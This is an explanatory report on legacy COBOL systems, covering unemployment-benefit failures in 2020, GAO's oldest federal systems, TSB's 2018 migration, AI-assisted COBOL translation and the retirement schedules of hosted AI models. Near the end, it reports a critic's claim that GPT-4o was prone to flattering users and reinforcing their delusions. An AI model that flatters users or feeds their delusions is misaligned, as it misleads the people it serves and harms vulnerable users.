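The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the day effect removes anything that affected every state on the same day, such as the declaration of a national emergency on 13 March. β is the extra change in spending in COBOL states after that date. It measures the harm done by old benefit systems only if spending in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

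COBOL states leaned Democratic and their residents were more cautious about the virus, which could have reduced spending however quickly the state paid benefits, because people who stay at home spend less. Without any controls, Navarrete finds that spending fell 4.1 percentage points further in COBOL states than in other states. Controlling for each state's Republican vote share in 2016 reduces the difference to 2.8 points, his preferred estimate. Further controls, including infection rates, poverty and education, leave it between 2.4 and 2.8 points. The gap was widest, at 4.4 points, 11 weeks after the emergency declaration, and was still 2.4 points at the end of the year.

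The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.3 points that implies a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 5.3 points. Navarrete also assigned the COBOL label to 28 states at random, 1,000 times, to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one. His result passed this test only at the 10% level, a fairly lenient standard.

COBOL states were also slower to pay. The share of claims that took more than 70 days rose by 2.1 percentage points more there than elsewhere, or by about 4 points with more controls. These records leave out the time people spent trying to file, so they may understate the difference. But long delays became common everywhere. Before the pandemic, fewer than 2.5% of claims in either group took that long, while from June to December 2020 the average across all states was about 18.7%. Most of the increase evidently came from causes common to both groups.

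A difference of a few points in delays also seems too small to explain a 2.8-point gap in spending. Navarrete cites an estimate by Ganong and colleagues that the $600 supplement raised total spending by 2.7%. If both figures are about right, slower payment in COBOL states reduced spending there by about as much as the entire supplement raised it, even though those states paid the supplement too. Navarrete's figure does include effects that the Ganong estimate leaves out, such as lost business for local shops. It may also include people who gave up applying, but his evidence for this disappears once he accounts for how generous each state's benefits were.

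The results by income are also puzzling. The gap was 1.4 points among the poorest quarter of consumers and 1.1 among the richest, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Navarrete expected little effect on the rich, who seldom lost their jobs. He suggests that the data on the poorest were too noisy, or that people who badly needed the money persisted with their claims. Old benefit systems probably did reduce spending, but some of the 2.8 points may come from other differences between the states.

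### How the estimate shrank

Navarrete has revised the study several times. Slashdot's *COBOLing Together Unemployment Insurance Benefits* (2021) reproduces the abstract of an early version, which contained much larger figures.

| Version | Extra fall in card spending in COBOL states | Estimated loss of GDP |
|---|---:|---|
| 2021 | 4.4 points | $181 billion (2012 dollars) |
| September 2024 | 2.8 points | $105 billion (2019 dollars) |
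| May 2026 | 2.8 points | $40 billion (2019 dollars) |

The first estimate of lost GDP is roughly $200 billion in 2019 dollars, so the estimate has since fallen by about four-fifths. The spending estimate probably fell from 4.4 to 2.8 points because of the control for politics, since Navarrete still finds 4.1 points without it. The 2.8-point estimate has not changed since, and the Atlanta Fed version of *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete 2025) repeats it.

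GDP is another matter. In Navarrete's *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (2024), the calculation covered the whole period from 13 March to the end of the year, about four-fifths of a year. The 2026 draft counts only the 121 days from April to July when the $600 supplement was in force. That change alone would reduce $105 billion to about $44 billion. The current calculation is

loss = 2.8% × (121 ÷ 365) × a year's consumer spending in the 28 states.

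Navarrete's measure of consumer spending excludes cars, housing and utilities, health care, financial services and spending by non-profit organisations, because card data may not capture them. These categories make up about half of all consumer spending, and he assumes that old systems had no effect on them. That assumption makes his estimate conservative, as he says. But he also attributes the whole spending gap to the benefit systems and counts every dollar of missing spending as a dollar of lost GDP, although some of the missing purchases would have been imports.

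The $40 billion loss that Navarrete estimates is about 0.3% of the COBOL states' GDP. He compares it with the cost of modernising, using a contract Wisconsin signed in 2021 for up to $16.5 million. Twenty-eight such contracts would cost less than $500 million, so even if the true loss was a tenth of his estimate, modernising would have been worth the money for the country as a whole. But each state would have paid for its own project, while much of the benefit would have gone to jobless people and the businesses they buy from. The comparison also assumes that each project stays within budget and produces a system that works in a crisis.

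### Whether COBOL was the cause

Florida had already replaced its system with CONNECT, but in 2020 it was among the states that processed claims worst. Dixon (2020), in *From Disrepair to Transformation*, told a congressional committee that officials resorted to handing out paper forms to crowds who could neither file online nor reach anyone by phone. In mid-April the state's benefit fund was still growing because the state had paid out so little.

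Dixon blames Florida's policy of limiting access to benefits, which she argues officials built into CONNECT. In the year after its launch, the state disqualified more than twice as many workers as before for being unavailable for work or not looking for it, although weekly claims fell by 20%. Dixon is not neutral, since she directs the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers and had earlier filed a complaint about CONNECT. Her comparison with Massachusetts and New Mexico is still useful. Both states modernised in a consortium with Florida and also had trouble with their new systems, but they went back to the vendor to improve them and, according to Dixon, avoided a failure like Florida's.

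Mississippi had also left COBOL before the pandemic, yet in May 2020 it made only 20.7% of its first payments within 21 days, when the federal government considers 87% acceptable. Rhode Island had not finished moving away from COBOL when the pandemic began, and in May 2021 it made 96% of its first payments on time, the highest share of any state. Two states don't overturn an average across 50, but they show that replacing COBOL was neither sufficient nor necessary for paying on time.

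No state paid unemployment benefits on time in 2020, according to Michele Evermore in WPG Talk Radio's *How NJ Cleaned Up its Unemployment Mess Since COVID* (2023). Evermore studied New Jersey's recovery for Rutgers University in *New Jersey's Worker-centered Approach to Improving the Administration of Unemployment Insurance* (2023). Boesch and colleagues describe the difficulty as nearly universal. In August 2020, the worst month, half the states made at most about 54% of their payments within 21 days.

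Many claims ran into trouble before COBOL code could have affected them much. An error page comes from a website, though a page that stalls may be waiting for the mainframe. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ makes unemployment process mobile-friendly, 'plain-language'* reports that people also misunderstood questions on the state's form. The state's labour commissioner, Robert Asaro-Angelo, says in NJBIZ's *$11M grant is improving NJ's unemployment system* that most delayed claims get held up early in the process.

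Wisconsin had too few people to sort out the claims that its computers could not. Its system rejected more than 250,000 claims in 2020, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years, and staff had to examine each one. The unit responsible grew from 16 people to 140, but in June the state was still working on claims from March. The effects of software and staffing are hard to separate, because a more automated system might have rejected fewer claims for staff to examine.

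State unemployment offices had been short of money for years. The federal government pays most of their running costs, and its grants shrink when claims fall, so the offices have the least money just before a recession. Dixon told the committee that this funding was $2.21 billion in 2001 and $2.14 billion in 2020. The 2001 figure is roughly $3.2 billion in 2020 prices, so the funding had lost about a third of its value. A state that couldn't afford to replace its COBOL system probably couldn't afford enough phone staff either, and Navarrete acknowledges that he can't attribute all of the difference between the states to COBOL.

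### Age, capacity and ease of change

People who call a system "legacy" may mean that it is old, that it can't handle a heavy load, or that it is hard to change. Separating these meanings makes the events of 2020 easier to understand.

The age of the software alone did little harm. Before the pandemic, states whose unemployment systems ran on COBOL had a smaller share of claims delayed by more than 70 days than states with newer systems. The COBOL programs had done the same job for decades, so programmers had plenty of time to find the mistakes.

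Capacity is the number of claims a system can handle in a given time, and the slowest step limits it. A faster mainframe would not have helped a claimant who couldn't load the form or whose claim was waiting for one of Wisconsin's 16 adjudicators. Agencies can often increase capacity without changing the COBOL code, by adding web servers or training more staff. A new system can also have too little capacity, as Florida's did.

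The strongest argument against COBOL is that its programs were slow and risky to adapt to new rules. Programmers who knew the language were scarce, and decades of amendments had tangled the code. The flat $600 and the slow start of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance are the best evidence of this difficulty. COBOL only partly explains them, though, because code in any language becomes tangled after enough additions. Congress also needed a rule that every state could apply, because people in states whose systems could not handle a percentage increase would have had to wait for their money.

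New Jersey improved its service after 2020 while its claims system still ran on COBOL. In 2021 the federal government chose New Jersey and Arkansas to test ways of making claims easier, according to the New Jersey Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Governor Murphy, Acting U.S. Labor Secretary Su, Commissioner Asaro-Angelo Highlight New Online* (2024). The state rewrote the application form, tested it with claimants and made it work on phones. Evermore found that the average applicant finished the new form 48 minutes faster than the old one. New Jersey reported in its 2025 submission to NASCIO, the association of state technology chiefs, that 460,469 people had applied through the new form since September 2023.

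The new form sends its data to the old mainframe. Asaro-Angelo explains in Route Fifty's *Inside the Department of Labor's collaboration with New Jersey* (2024) that the state chose not to begin with the hardest part of the system. It strengthened that part instead, partly by hiring more people with COBOL experience. These changes directly addressed the confusing questions and the shortage of programmers without the risk of moving every claim to a new program at once.

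New Jersey may not pay people sooner just because its form is quicker, and the state has not had a surge of claims like that of 2020 since it introduced the form. The benefit rules are still in the COBOL code, so another new federal programme could cause some of the same delays. New Jersey describes replacing the mainframe as a long-term project, and claimants have less reason to press for it now that they have a better form.

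## Why old systems are hard to replace, and whether AI translation changes that

New Jersey's new claim form still sends its data to a COBOL mainframe. Many banks and government agencies have also kept old programs because replacing them is expensive and risky. AI models can now translate COBOL into newer languages, which should lower the cost of replacement, but how much that helps depends on why the systems are hard to replace.

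### How much COBOL there is

Estimates of the COBOL still in use range from about 200 billion lines to more than 800 billion. Wisconsin's unemployment system had about 8.6 million lines in 2020, so 800 billion would be enough for roughly 93,000 systems of that size.

The lowest figure probably dates from 1997. The anonymous Slashdot post *Are We Overestimating the Number of COBOL Transactions Each Day?* (2021) traces it to a survey of 421 companies by DataPro, a research firm that Gartner bought that year. According to the post, DataPro used the answers to estimate worldwide totals, and later writers credited the better-known Gartner. The post doesn't reproduce the survey, so this history is plausible but unproven. The survey's reported figures are also hard to reconcile. At 5 billion new lines a year, writing 200 billion lines would have taken 40 years, but COBOL was only 38 years old.

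People disagree about where a similar figure, 220 billion, came from. The Stack, a technology news site, attributes it to Reuters in 2017, while Planet Mainframe's *COBOL, the incessant number cruncher* attributes it to Gartner in the 1990s. COBOLworx's *HackaDay on “The Inevitable Return of COBOL”* names Micro Focus, a company that sells COBOL tools. The figure can't have originated with Reuters in 2017, because Coding Horror's *COBOL*, a 2009 blog post, quotes it.

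The figure of 800 billion lines of COBOL comes from a survey of 1,104 technology staff in 49 countries that Micro Focus commissioned, and IT Jungle (2022) stresses that it is an estimate. The increase from 220 billion over five years can't be real growth, because the extra 580 billion lines would take almost 390 years to write at the rate of 1.5 billion a year that COBOLworx quotes from Micro Focus. The Open Mainframe Project, an industry group, estimated 250 billion. Fortune (2023) gave a range of 220 to 800 billion, but its source was OpenText, which had taken over Micro Focus. A great deal of COBOL clearly exists, but none of these numbers is reliable enough to show whether the amount is rising or falling.

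The percentages are less reliable still. According to the Slashdot post, DataPro surveyed only mainframe owners, so its finding that COBOL made up 60–80% of code applied to mainframes, not to all software. The claim that COBOL handles 95% of cash machine transactions seems to have started as the share of credit companies with mainframes that used them to process card payments, perhaps 19 companies out of 20. Better evidence for banking comes from people who work on the systems. Michael Abbott, head of banking at the consultancy Accenture, told Fortune that the core systems of the vast majority of major banks rely on COBOL. Accenture sells advice on replacing such systems, but Abbott would at least have seen them himself.

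### The US government's oldest critical systems

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has better records of individual systems. For *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), GAO asked 24 agencies to name the three systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the 69 systems they named on 16 attributes, including age, cost, vendor support and security, and listed the 11 with the highest scores. GAO withheld the systems' names for security reasons.

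| Agency | What the system does | Age in years | Yearly cost, $ million | Planned completion of replacement |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Agriculture | Personnel and payroll | 41 | 103.8 | 2031 |
| Commerce | Financial management | 30 | 41.4 | October 2026 |
| Defense | Managing and paying contracts | 60 | 8.7 | No date |
| Energy | Staff records | 25 | 4.4 | Not begun |
| Health and Human Services | Patient care and administration | 55 | 71.0 | 2035 |
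| Homeland Security | Fingerprints and other biometrics | 30 | 156.0 | September 2026 |
| Interior | Remote operation of dams and power plants | 23 | 2.3 | August 2027 |
| Transportation | Aeronautical information | 31 | 17.9 | 2030 |
| Treasury | Business tax records | 59 | 331.8 | No date |
| Treasury | Tax cases, notices and refunds | 51 | 15.0 | No date |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Radiation monitoring | 51 | 1.6 | Late 2027 or 2028 |

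The 11 systems cost about $754 million a year to run, and the business tax system accounts for 44% of that. Some of the costs are incomplete; the Defense figure, for example, covers only one of the two agencies that use the system. The ages refer to the original software, and the oldest hardware behind the 51-year-old tax case system had been in place for six months. Eight of the 11 systems use old programming languages, though not always COBOL.

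The Defense Department announced in March 2000 that it would retire its contract system in October 2002. It missed that date because the technology of the time couldn't support the system's complex functions, and it has since struggled to fund a replacement. The developers and technical experts who maintain the existing system are now over 60 on average.

Its finances help to explain the delay. Modernising the system would cost $60–90 million and save between $870,000 and $2.6 million a year. At a rate of 7%, interest on even the lower cost would be $4.2 million a year, so judged by savings alone, the department is always better off waiting. The Treasury expects to save nothing by replacing its tax case system. The argument for replacing either system depends on the risks of keeping it, which are much harder to put in a budget request.

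Progress has been slow elsewhere too. By February 2025 agencies had modernised three of the ten critical systems on GAO's 2019 list. A bill introduced in the House on 21 April 2026 would make agencies list all their legacy systems and write five-year plans for them, according to CGI (2026), a technology contractor. Congress has also set up a modernisation fund. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that by June 2025 the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects, which had saved $13.5 million. The projects with savings estimates are expected to save $1.06 billion eventually.

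### What a new system has to reproduce

Old programs are hard to replace mainly because the code is usually the only complete description of what they do. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* describes how a team has to extract the business processes embedded in an old system before it can rewrite the system. The US tax agency told GAO that its programs contain "hard coded business rules", such as a tax threshold written directly into the calculations.

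Sources disagree somewhat about how hard old COBOL is to understand. DW, the German broadcaster, reports warnings that banks run "dark code" nobody understands any more. Jay Moseley, a retired COBOL programmer, told DW that the language is self-documenting, and that he could mostly work out what a 40-year-old program was doing and why. He is probably right about a single program, but several thousand programs that pass files to one another are harder to understand, and even readable code may not show which law or customer complaint led somebody to add a rule.

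The data are also hard to migrate, because over forty years staff come to use records in ways the designers never planned. Suppose a pension office had no field for "payment suspended", so clerks entered 31 December 1999 as the date of death. The old program treats that date as a suspension, but a new one that treats it as a real date of death would stop those people's pensions permanently. The migration team has to find such conventions in millions of records and decide what each one means.

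Finally, the new system has to match the old one's results exactly, even where the old results are slightly odd. When COBOL stores an amount of money, it normally cuts off extra decimal places unless the programmer tells it to round. Interest of 1.5% on £1,234.56 is £18.5184, which COBOL stores as £18.51. A new program that rounds to the nearest penny gives £18.52. The difference averages half a penny per calculation, so a bank that credits interest monthly to five million accounts would pay out about £300,000 more a year. Its statements would also stop matching those from the old system, and testers would see every mismatch as a possible fault.

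### One weekend, many stages, or a new front

An organisation can move everything at once, which engineers call a "big bang". It stops the old system on a Friday, copies the data and starts the new one on Monday. This avoids the expense of running both systems together and any doubt among staff about which one holds the correct record. But all the mistakes the tests missed affect everyone at once, and the organisation may be unable to go back, because by Tuesday the new system holds transactions that are missing from the old one.

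Gradual replacement moves one function, office or group of customers at a time. A mistake affects fewer people, and the team can correct it before the next stage. But the old and new systems have to run side by side for a long time, with temporary links between them. If a bank has moved its savings accounts but not its mortgages, a mortgage payment from savings has to be recorded correctly in both systems. Programmers have to write and test those links, then discard them once the move is complete. A project can also run out of money halfway, leaving the operator with two systems to maintain for years.

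Wrapping leaves the old program in place and puts a new interface in front of it, as New Jersey did with its claim form. It is the cheapest and safest choice in the short term, and users may notice an improvement within months. But it does not change the rules inside the program or ease the shortage of people who can change them. It also adds to what depends on the old system, although it can make later replacement easier if everyone connects only through the new interface.

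In the Micro Focus survey, 64% of respondents preferred modernising their existing COBOL to what IT Jungle calls "rip and replace". That result may be biased, because the respondents work with COBOL and a company that profits from it paid for the survey. But switching completely is risky, as the British bank TSB discovered.

### TSB's migration

TSB became independent of Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems, which it could have used until 2024. They were stable, according to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, but expensive. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a version of Sabadell's own platform. TSB expected the move to cut its costs by £160 million a year, Computer Weekly reports. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, Sabis, was to build and run the British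 version. The work involved more than 70 suppliers and 1,400 people, according to ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* (2019).

TSB's managers first chose a date for the move, November 2017, and then planned the tasks to fit it. They later conceded that they had based the date on "very little information". In September 2017 they postponed the move and publicly promised a date in early 2018, almost a month before the board approved a new plan. Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB hired to review the failure, thought the board should have asked how the bank could be ready only four months late when some of the work was seven months behind. The BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* covers the review.

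The new platform ran in two data centres at once so that one could take over if the other failed. TSB had planned to test how the two worked together under load. A few weeks before the move, its technology department accepted a proposal from Sabis to test only one. The department decided this informally, kept no record of the decision and did not regard it as a risk. Testing continued until 17 April 2018, and the next day the board considered a 972-page memo on whether the bank was ready. The platform had more than 2,000 known defects related to testing, but the board had heard of only about 800.

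TSB moved most of its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but the platform began to fail almost immediately. Errors in how the two data centres worked together threw customers out of the app and the website. Many then phoned or went to a branch, which put more load on services that had their own faults. The problems affected all 550 branches, and up to 1.9 million of the bank's 5.2 million customers could not bank online, some for weeks. Some callers waited 90 minutes for an answer. Fraudsters took advantage of the confusion, and fraud attacks on TSB peaked at 70 times the usual number.

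TSB could not return to Lloyds' systems after the move. It did not get back to normal until December 2018, and it received 225,492 complaints in just under a year. The failure cost the bank £330 million in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses, about as much as it had hoped to save in two years. QA Financial links the episode to TSB's loss of £105.4 million for 2018.

Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, after a discount for settling, according to the Bank of England. They found that TSB had planned the migration badly and had failed to manage the risks of relying on Sabis. TSB never formally assessed whether Sabis could build the platform on time and run it reliably. It also accepted assurances from Sabis's suppliers without checking whether Sabis had scrutinized those assurances. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer,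 Carlos Abarca, £81,620 (*Final Notice*, 2023). Paul Pester, the chief executive at the time, blamed Sabis and said that nobody had told him or the board about the reduced testing.

The Slaughter and May review criticised TSB's decision to move nearly everything at once. TSB had moved a few functions earlier, and some of those moves caused outages and slow recoveries. Managers treated these as early problems that would pass as the platform matured. Moving in stages helps only if the organisation is prepared to stop when an early stage goes badly.

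### Moving in stages

The US Commerce Department has had more success replacing its 1994 financial system, one bureau at a time. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) switched in October 2023, and by the 2024 fiscal year it no longer used the old system for its official accounts, according to GAO. The Census Bureau was due to follow in 2025 and the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2026. The other bureaus could keep using the old system while NOAA got used to the new one.

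The programme began around 2009, stopped from 2013 to 2018, and reached its first bureau a year late. An accounting system with 7,800 users is far easier to replace than a retail bank's systems. GAO does not report how well the new system works from day to day, so the success is limited to moving a large organisation off the old system without a reported breakdown.

Replacing a system in stages can limit the damage if the new one is poor. The Department of Veterans Affairs introduced new patient-record software at five medical centres between 2020 and 2022, then stopped the rollout in April 2023 after clinicians and veterans complained. Users at those five centres were still generally unhappy in 2025, but the department had not brought the same problems to all its other hospitals.

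### Translating COBOL with AI

AI could reduce the work at several points. A model can explain an unfamiliar program, list the files it reads, find each place where a rule appears and rewrite the code in a language such as Java. IBM began selling an AI tool that translates COBOL into Java in 2023. In February 2026 Anthropic said its programming tool, Claude Code, could automate much of the analysis that makes COBOL projects slow, including tracing how programs depend on one another. Shares in IBM, the leading maker of mainframes, fell by about 13% on the day of the announcement.

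The fall reflected investors' fear that customers would find it easier to leave IBM's machines. It is poor evidence of how well AI translates COBOL, because Anthropic was promoting a product and the investors hadn't tested it on a bank's programs. A customer can also translate its COBOL into Java and keep running it on an IBM mainframe, so better translation wouldn't necessarily make customers leave IBM.

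After a technical study recommended automated translation in September 2024, the Defense Department began testing tools that convert the code of its 60-year-old contract system into a modern language. GAO does not say whether these tools use AI models. Even with automated translation, officials estimated that stabilising the system would take two to three years once they had the money. That work includes updating the code, redesigning the database and moving to cloud computing.

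### Checking that the translation behaves the same

A translated program can run without errors and still pay somebody the wrong amount, so the team needs evidence that the old and new programs give the same results. The simplest way to get it is to record real inputs, run them through both programs and compare the outputs. If a state replays three million old unemployment claims and finds no difference, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one claim in a million would come out differently.

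That holds only for claims like the ones it replayed. A rule for a rare event, such as a disaster or a new federal programme, may not appear in the records. Programs also have too many combinations of conditions to test. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a billion ways, so three million claims would cover at most 0.3% of them.

Software can generate tests for the missing cases. IBM researchers have built a tool that analyses a COBOL program's branches and works out inputs that reach each one. It replaces outside files and databases with stand-ins, runs equivalent tests on the COBOL and the translated Java, and compares the results. They built it because they do not trust a model's translation without a check. The method finds many differences that replaying old records would miss, but it still tests only a sample of the program's behaviour, and a stand-in may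 not behave exactly like the real database. A mathematical proof would cover every input, but proving that two large business systems are equivalent is much harder than testing them, and someone would first have to specify precisely how the surrounding files and databases behave.

AI can also help with this work by writing tests, investigating mismatches and suggesting what an odd rule was for. But if the same model misreads a rule and then writes both the translation and the test, the test may pass even though the translation is wrong. Comparing the translation's output with the old program's avoids this, because the correct answer then comes from the old program rather than the model's interpretation of the rule.

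Even a perfect translation leaves some risks. The Prudential Regulation Authority traced TSB's technical problems mainly to configuration, capacity and coding. Comparing outputs one transaction at a time might have caught some of the coding errors, but not the failure of two data centres to work together under load. A faithful translation solves the shortage of COBOL programmers, but it also copies the old program's tangled rules, so the next change in the law may be no easier to implement.

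Cheaper translation could still change an operator's decision. In the earlier invented example, migration cost 20 million, and the operator preferred to wait unless the cost fell below about 12.9 million. Suppose writing the new code accounts for 5 million. If AI made that part free, the migration would cost 15 million and the operator would still wait. If AI also halved the cost of testing, moving the data and everything else, the total would fall to 7.5 million and the operator would migrate at once. Savings on testing and the other work may therefore matter more than savings on translation.

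### The Social Security Administration

In March 2025, Wired reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, planned to move the US Social Security Administration off COBOL within months. The agency pays pensions and disability benefits to tens of millions of people, and it had more than 60 million lines of COBOL. Wired's sources thought this schedule would probably require generative AI to translate the code.

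The agency's own timetable was longer. In February 2025, a month before Wired's article, it expected to need at least two more years to modernise a system that was already among the ten critical systems on GAO's 2019 list. That system was one of three the agency named for GAO's review, aged 39, 43 and 50 years. All three use old languages, but their vendors still support them, and the agency reported no known security flaws that only modernisation could fix.

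GAO's July 2025 report still lists that work as in progress. In a letter responding to the report, the agency wrote that it was continuing to evaluate its old systems and to modernise them as its budget allowed. GAO's summary of the letter doesn't mention a plan to finish within months or the use of AI. The agency might be able to produce 60 million lines of new code within months, but it would also have to check the new system's results against decades of benefit records before it could safely use the system to pay anyone.

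## Retiring AI models on a schedule

A company that builds on a hosted AI model loses access to it when the provider retires it, so the company can't put off replacing it for decades, as an agency that runs COBOL on its own mainframe can. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has scheduled its API shutdown for 11 December 2026, 16 months later, whereas Microsoft patched Windows XP for more than twelve years.

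Retirements are also frequent. On 22 April 2026 alone, OpenAI set shutdown dates for 27 models and variants, according to its *Deprecations* page. Anthropic says it has to retire old models to make room for new ones because the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number it serves.

### How much notice customers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, such as those adapted for programming. It may retire preview models, offered for early testing, with as little as two weeks' notice. All these periods can be shorter if safety or compliance requires it. A customer that needs more time can ask OpenAI's sales team about dedicated capacity, which means paying for computers that keep running the model after other customers lose access.

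Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. An older version, *Model Deprecations*, promised six months' notice and at least a year of availability from launch.

Google publishes a shutdown schedule for its Gemini models, and Google Cloud lists release and retirement dates for its current stable models, so customers can see how long a model should last before they build on it. Preview models can be withdrawn with much less notice. On 11 November 2025, Google announced that two preview models for generating video would shut down the next day.

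These terms cover only the provider's own service, and companies that resell access set their own dates. Anthropic's API stopped offering Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, according to *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation service Make. Amazon's customers could use the model until 14 October. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gave a shutdown date of 23 August 2026 for Claude 3 Haiku, while Amazon kept it until 10 September in most places and until November in others.

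Resellers and other intermediaries can also drop a model early, so the provider's six months' notice is little use to people who depend on an intermediary that gives less. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its programming assistant 25 days' notice that GPT-4.1 would be removed on 1 June, more than seven months before OpenAI's shutdown date for the model. At RWTH Aachen, a German university, staff and students had 12 days to stop using GPT-4o, according to RWTH Aachen IT Center's *Default Model Update and gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini Model Discontinuation (v1.14.0)* (2026).

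### Paying to stay on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models through Amazon Bedrock, which classifies each model as Active, Legacy or End-of-Life. Active models are sold normally. Legacy models have an end date and are closed to new customers, and existing customers may lose access to a model if they don't use it for 15 days. When a model reaches End-of-Life, AWS removes it and requests to it fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider.

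AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises that models launched before 7 September 2026 will stay on Bedrock for at least 12 months, including at least six in the Legacy state. After at least three months as Legacy, a model enters "public extended access" for at least three more months. Customers can keep using it during that period, but AWS tells them to expect a higher price, set by the company that made the model.

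From 1 December 2025, extended access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Amazon Bedrock cost twice the standard price. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. The standard price of the model's second version is $3 per million tokens sent to it and $15 per million tokens it produces, according to AWS's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (Amazon Bedrock Edition)*. The extended-access prices were $6 and $30, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*.

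Suppose the insurance claims tool summarises 100,000 letters a month, and each one takes 2,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. At the standard price, input costs $600 and output $450, for a total of $1,050 a month. Extended access doubles that to $2,100, so three more months cost $3,150 more than they would at the standard price. That may be less than the cost of testing a replacement, but the software firm will have to pay for that test anyway, because extended access ends on a fixed date. Microsoft's price for Windows 10 patches also doubles, but a PC keeps working if its owner doesn't pay.

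Some customers could avoid the increase. The extended-access price is twice the old price for an immediate answer, but AWS charges half price for requests it can process later in a batch. An insurer that could wait until the next morning for its summaries could have switched to batches and paid no more than before.

The terms are different for models launched from 7 September 2026. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a Legacy period of six months for most of these models but only 45 days for others, and each model's information page gives the period and the earliest possible end date. These terms don't mention public extended access, so customers lose a published way to get more time, although they can still try to negotiate it privately.

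AWS hasn't always met even the older minimum. Its table shows Claude 3 Haiku becoming Legacy in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore on 10 October 2026 and reaching end of life there on 13 November, 34 days later. Extended access also began on 10 October. Customers in those regions kept the model two months longer than customers in most other regions, but got much less formal notice.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

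OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, its consumer product, when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI models, pointed out that there was "no deprecation period at all". Users lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. Many objected, and the next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could choose it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Restoring it was probably easy because OpenAI had never stopped running the model for API customers.

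OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes that style as people-pleasing and reports that some users had become attached to the model. Less than two weeks before the GPT-5 launch, a group in San Francisco had already held a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, with eulogies. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that AI companies should now expect such reactions, though it admits that the mourners were easy to dismiss as eccentric. This kind of attachment makes users reluctant to switch models, a problem that hardly arises with a payroll program.

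Users' attachment to a model may also be a reason to retire it. According to VentureBeat, a critic named Terre argued that GPT-4o's training made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing users' delusions. He saw the campaign to save it as evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If he is right, a provider can't simply use protest to measure the harm of removing a model. But people also protest when they lose a useful tool, and a provider can't tell from the strength of a protest which kind of user is protesting.

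On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users only fifteen days' notice. OpenAI's reasons were that newer models now offered more control over personality and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI said business, enterprise and education customers could use it until 3 April in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks.

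Press reports equated the 0.1% with 800,000 people, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a number of people. The 800,000 appears to be 0.1% of 800 million, roughly the number of people then reported to use ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of daily users, then fewer than 800,000 people chose GPT-4o on a given day. The number who chose it at least occasionally could have been larger, since not all of them would have used it every day.

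The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, who had to select it instead of the default. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

GPT-4o was too embedded to retire in August 2025, in the sense that OpenAI wouldn't accept the consequences of removing it. Six months later, OpenAI was willing to accept them. It had the technical power to remove the model both times, but the number of people still using it and the alternatives available to them had changed.

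OpenAI announced no changes to the API in January, but it was already withdrawing one version of GPT-4o from it. That version, chatgpt-4o-latest, was meant for developers who wanted the model as it ran in ChatGPT. OpenAI shut it down on 17 February 2026 after three months' notice. It recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as the replacement, then retired that on 23 July, so developers who followed the advice had to move twice in just over five months.

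The original GPT-4o of May 2024 was scheduled for API shutdown on 23 October 2026, and the two remaining general-purpose versions are due to be shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced the January date on 14 October, giving three months' notice instead of the six it promises. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance, but its notice mentioned neither. On 1 December, TecAdmin's developer guide *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) still listed the January date.

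### Why a newer model is not an exact substitute

A team that translates a COBOL program can require the new program to match the old one to the penny, but nobody can require that of a new AI model, because no document specifies how the old model behaves. GPT-4o's behavior, such as the length of its summaries, comes from training, and developers discover it by trying the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI was considering whether its newer model, o4-mini, could replace o3-mini. Ted Sanders of OpenAI expected o4-mini to be much better, but wrote that "it's impossible to prevent regression on 100% use cases/prompts", especially where developers had tuned their instructions to the older model's quirks (quoted in Willison, 2025). He didn't want to force developers to change models every few months. OpenAI shut down both models on 23 October 2026.

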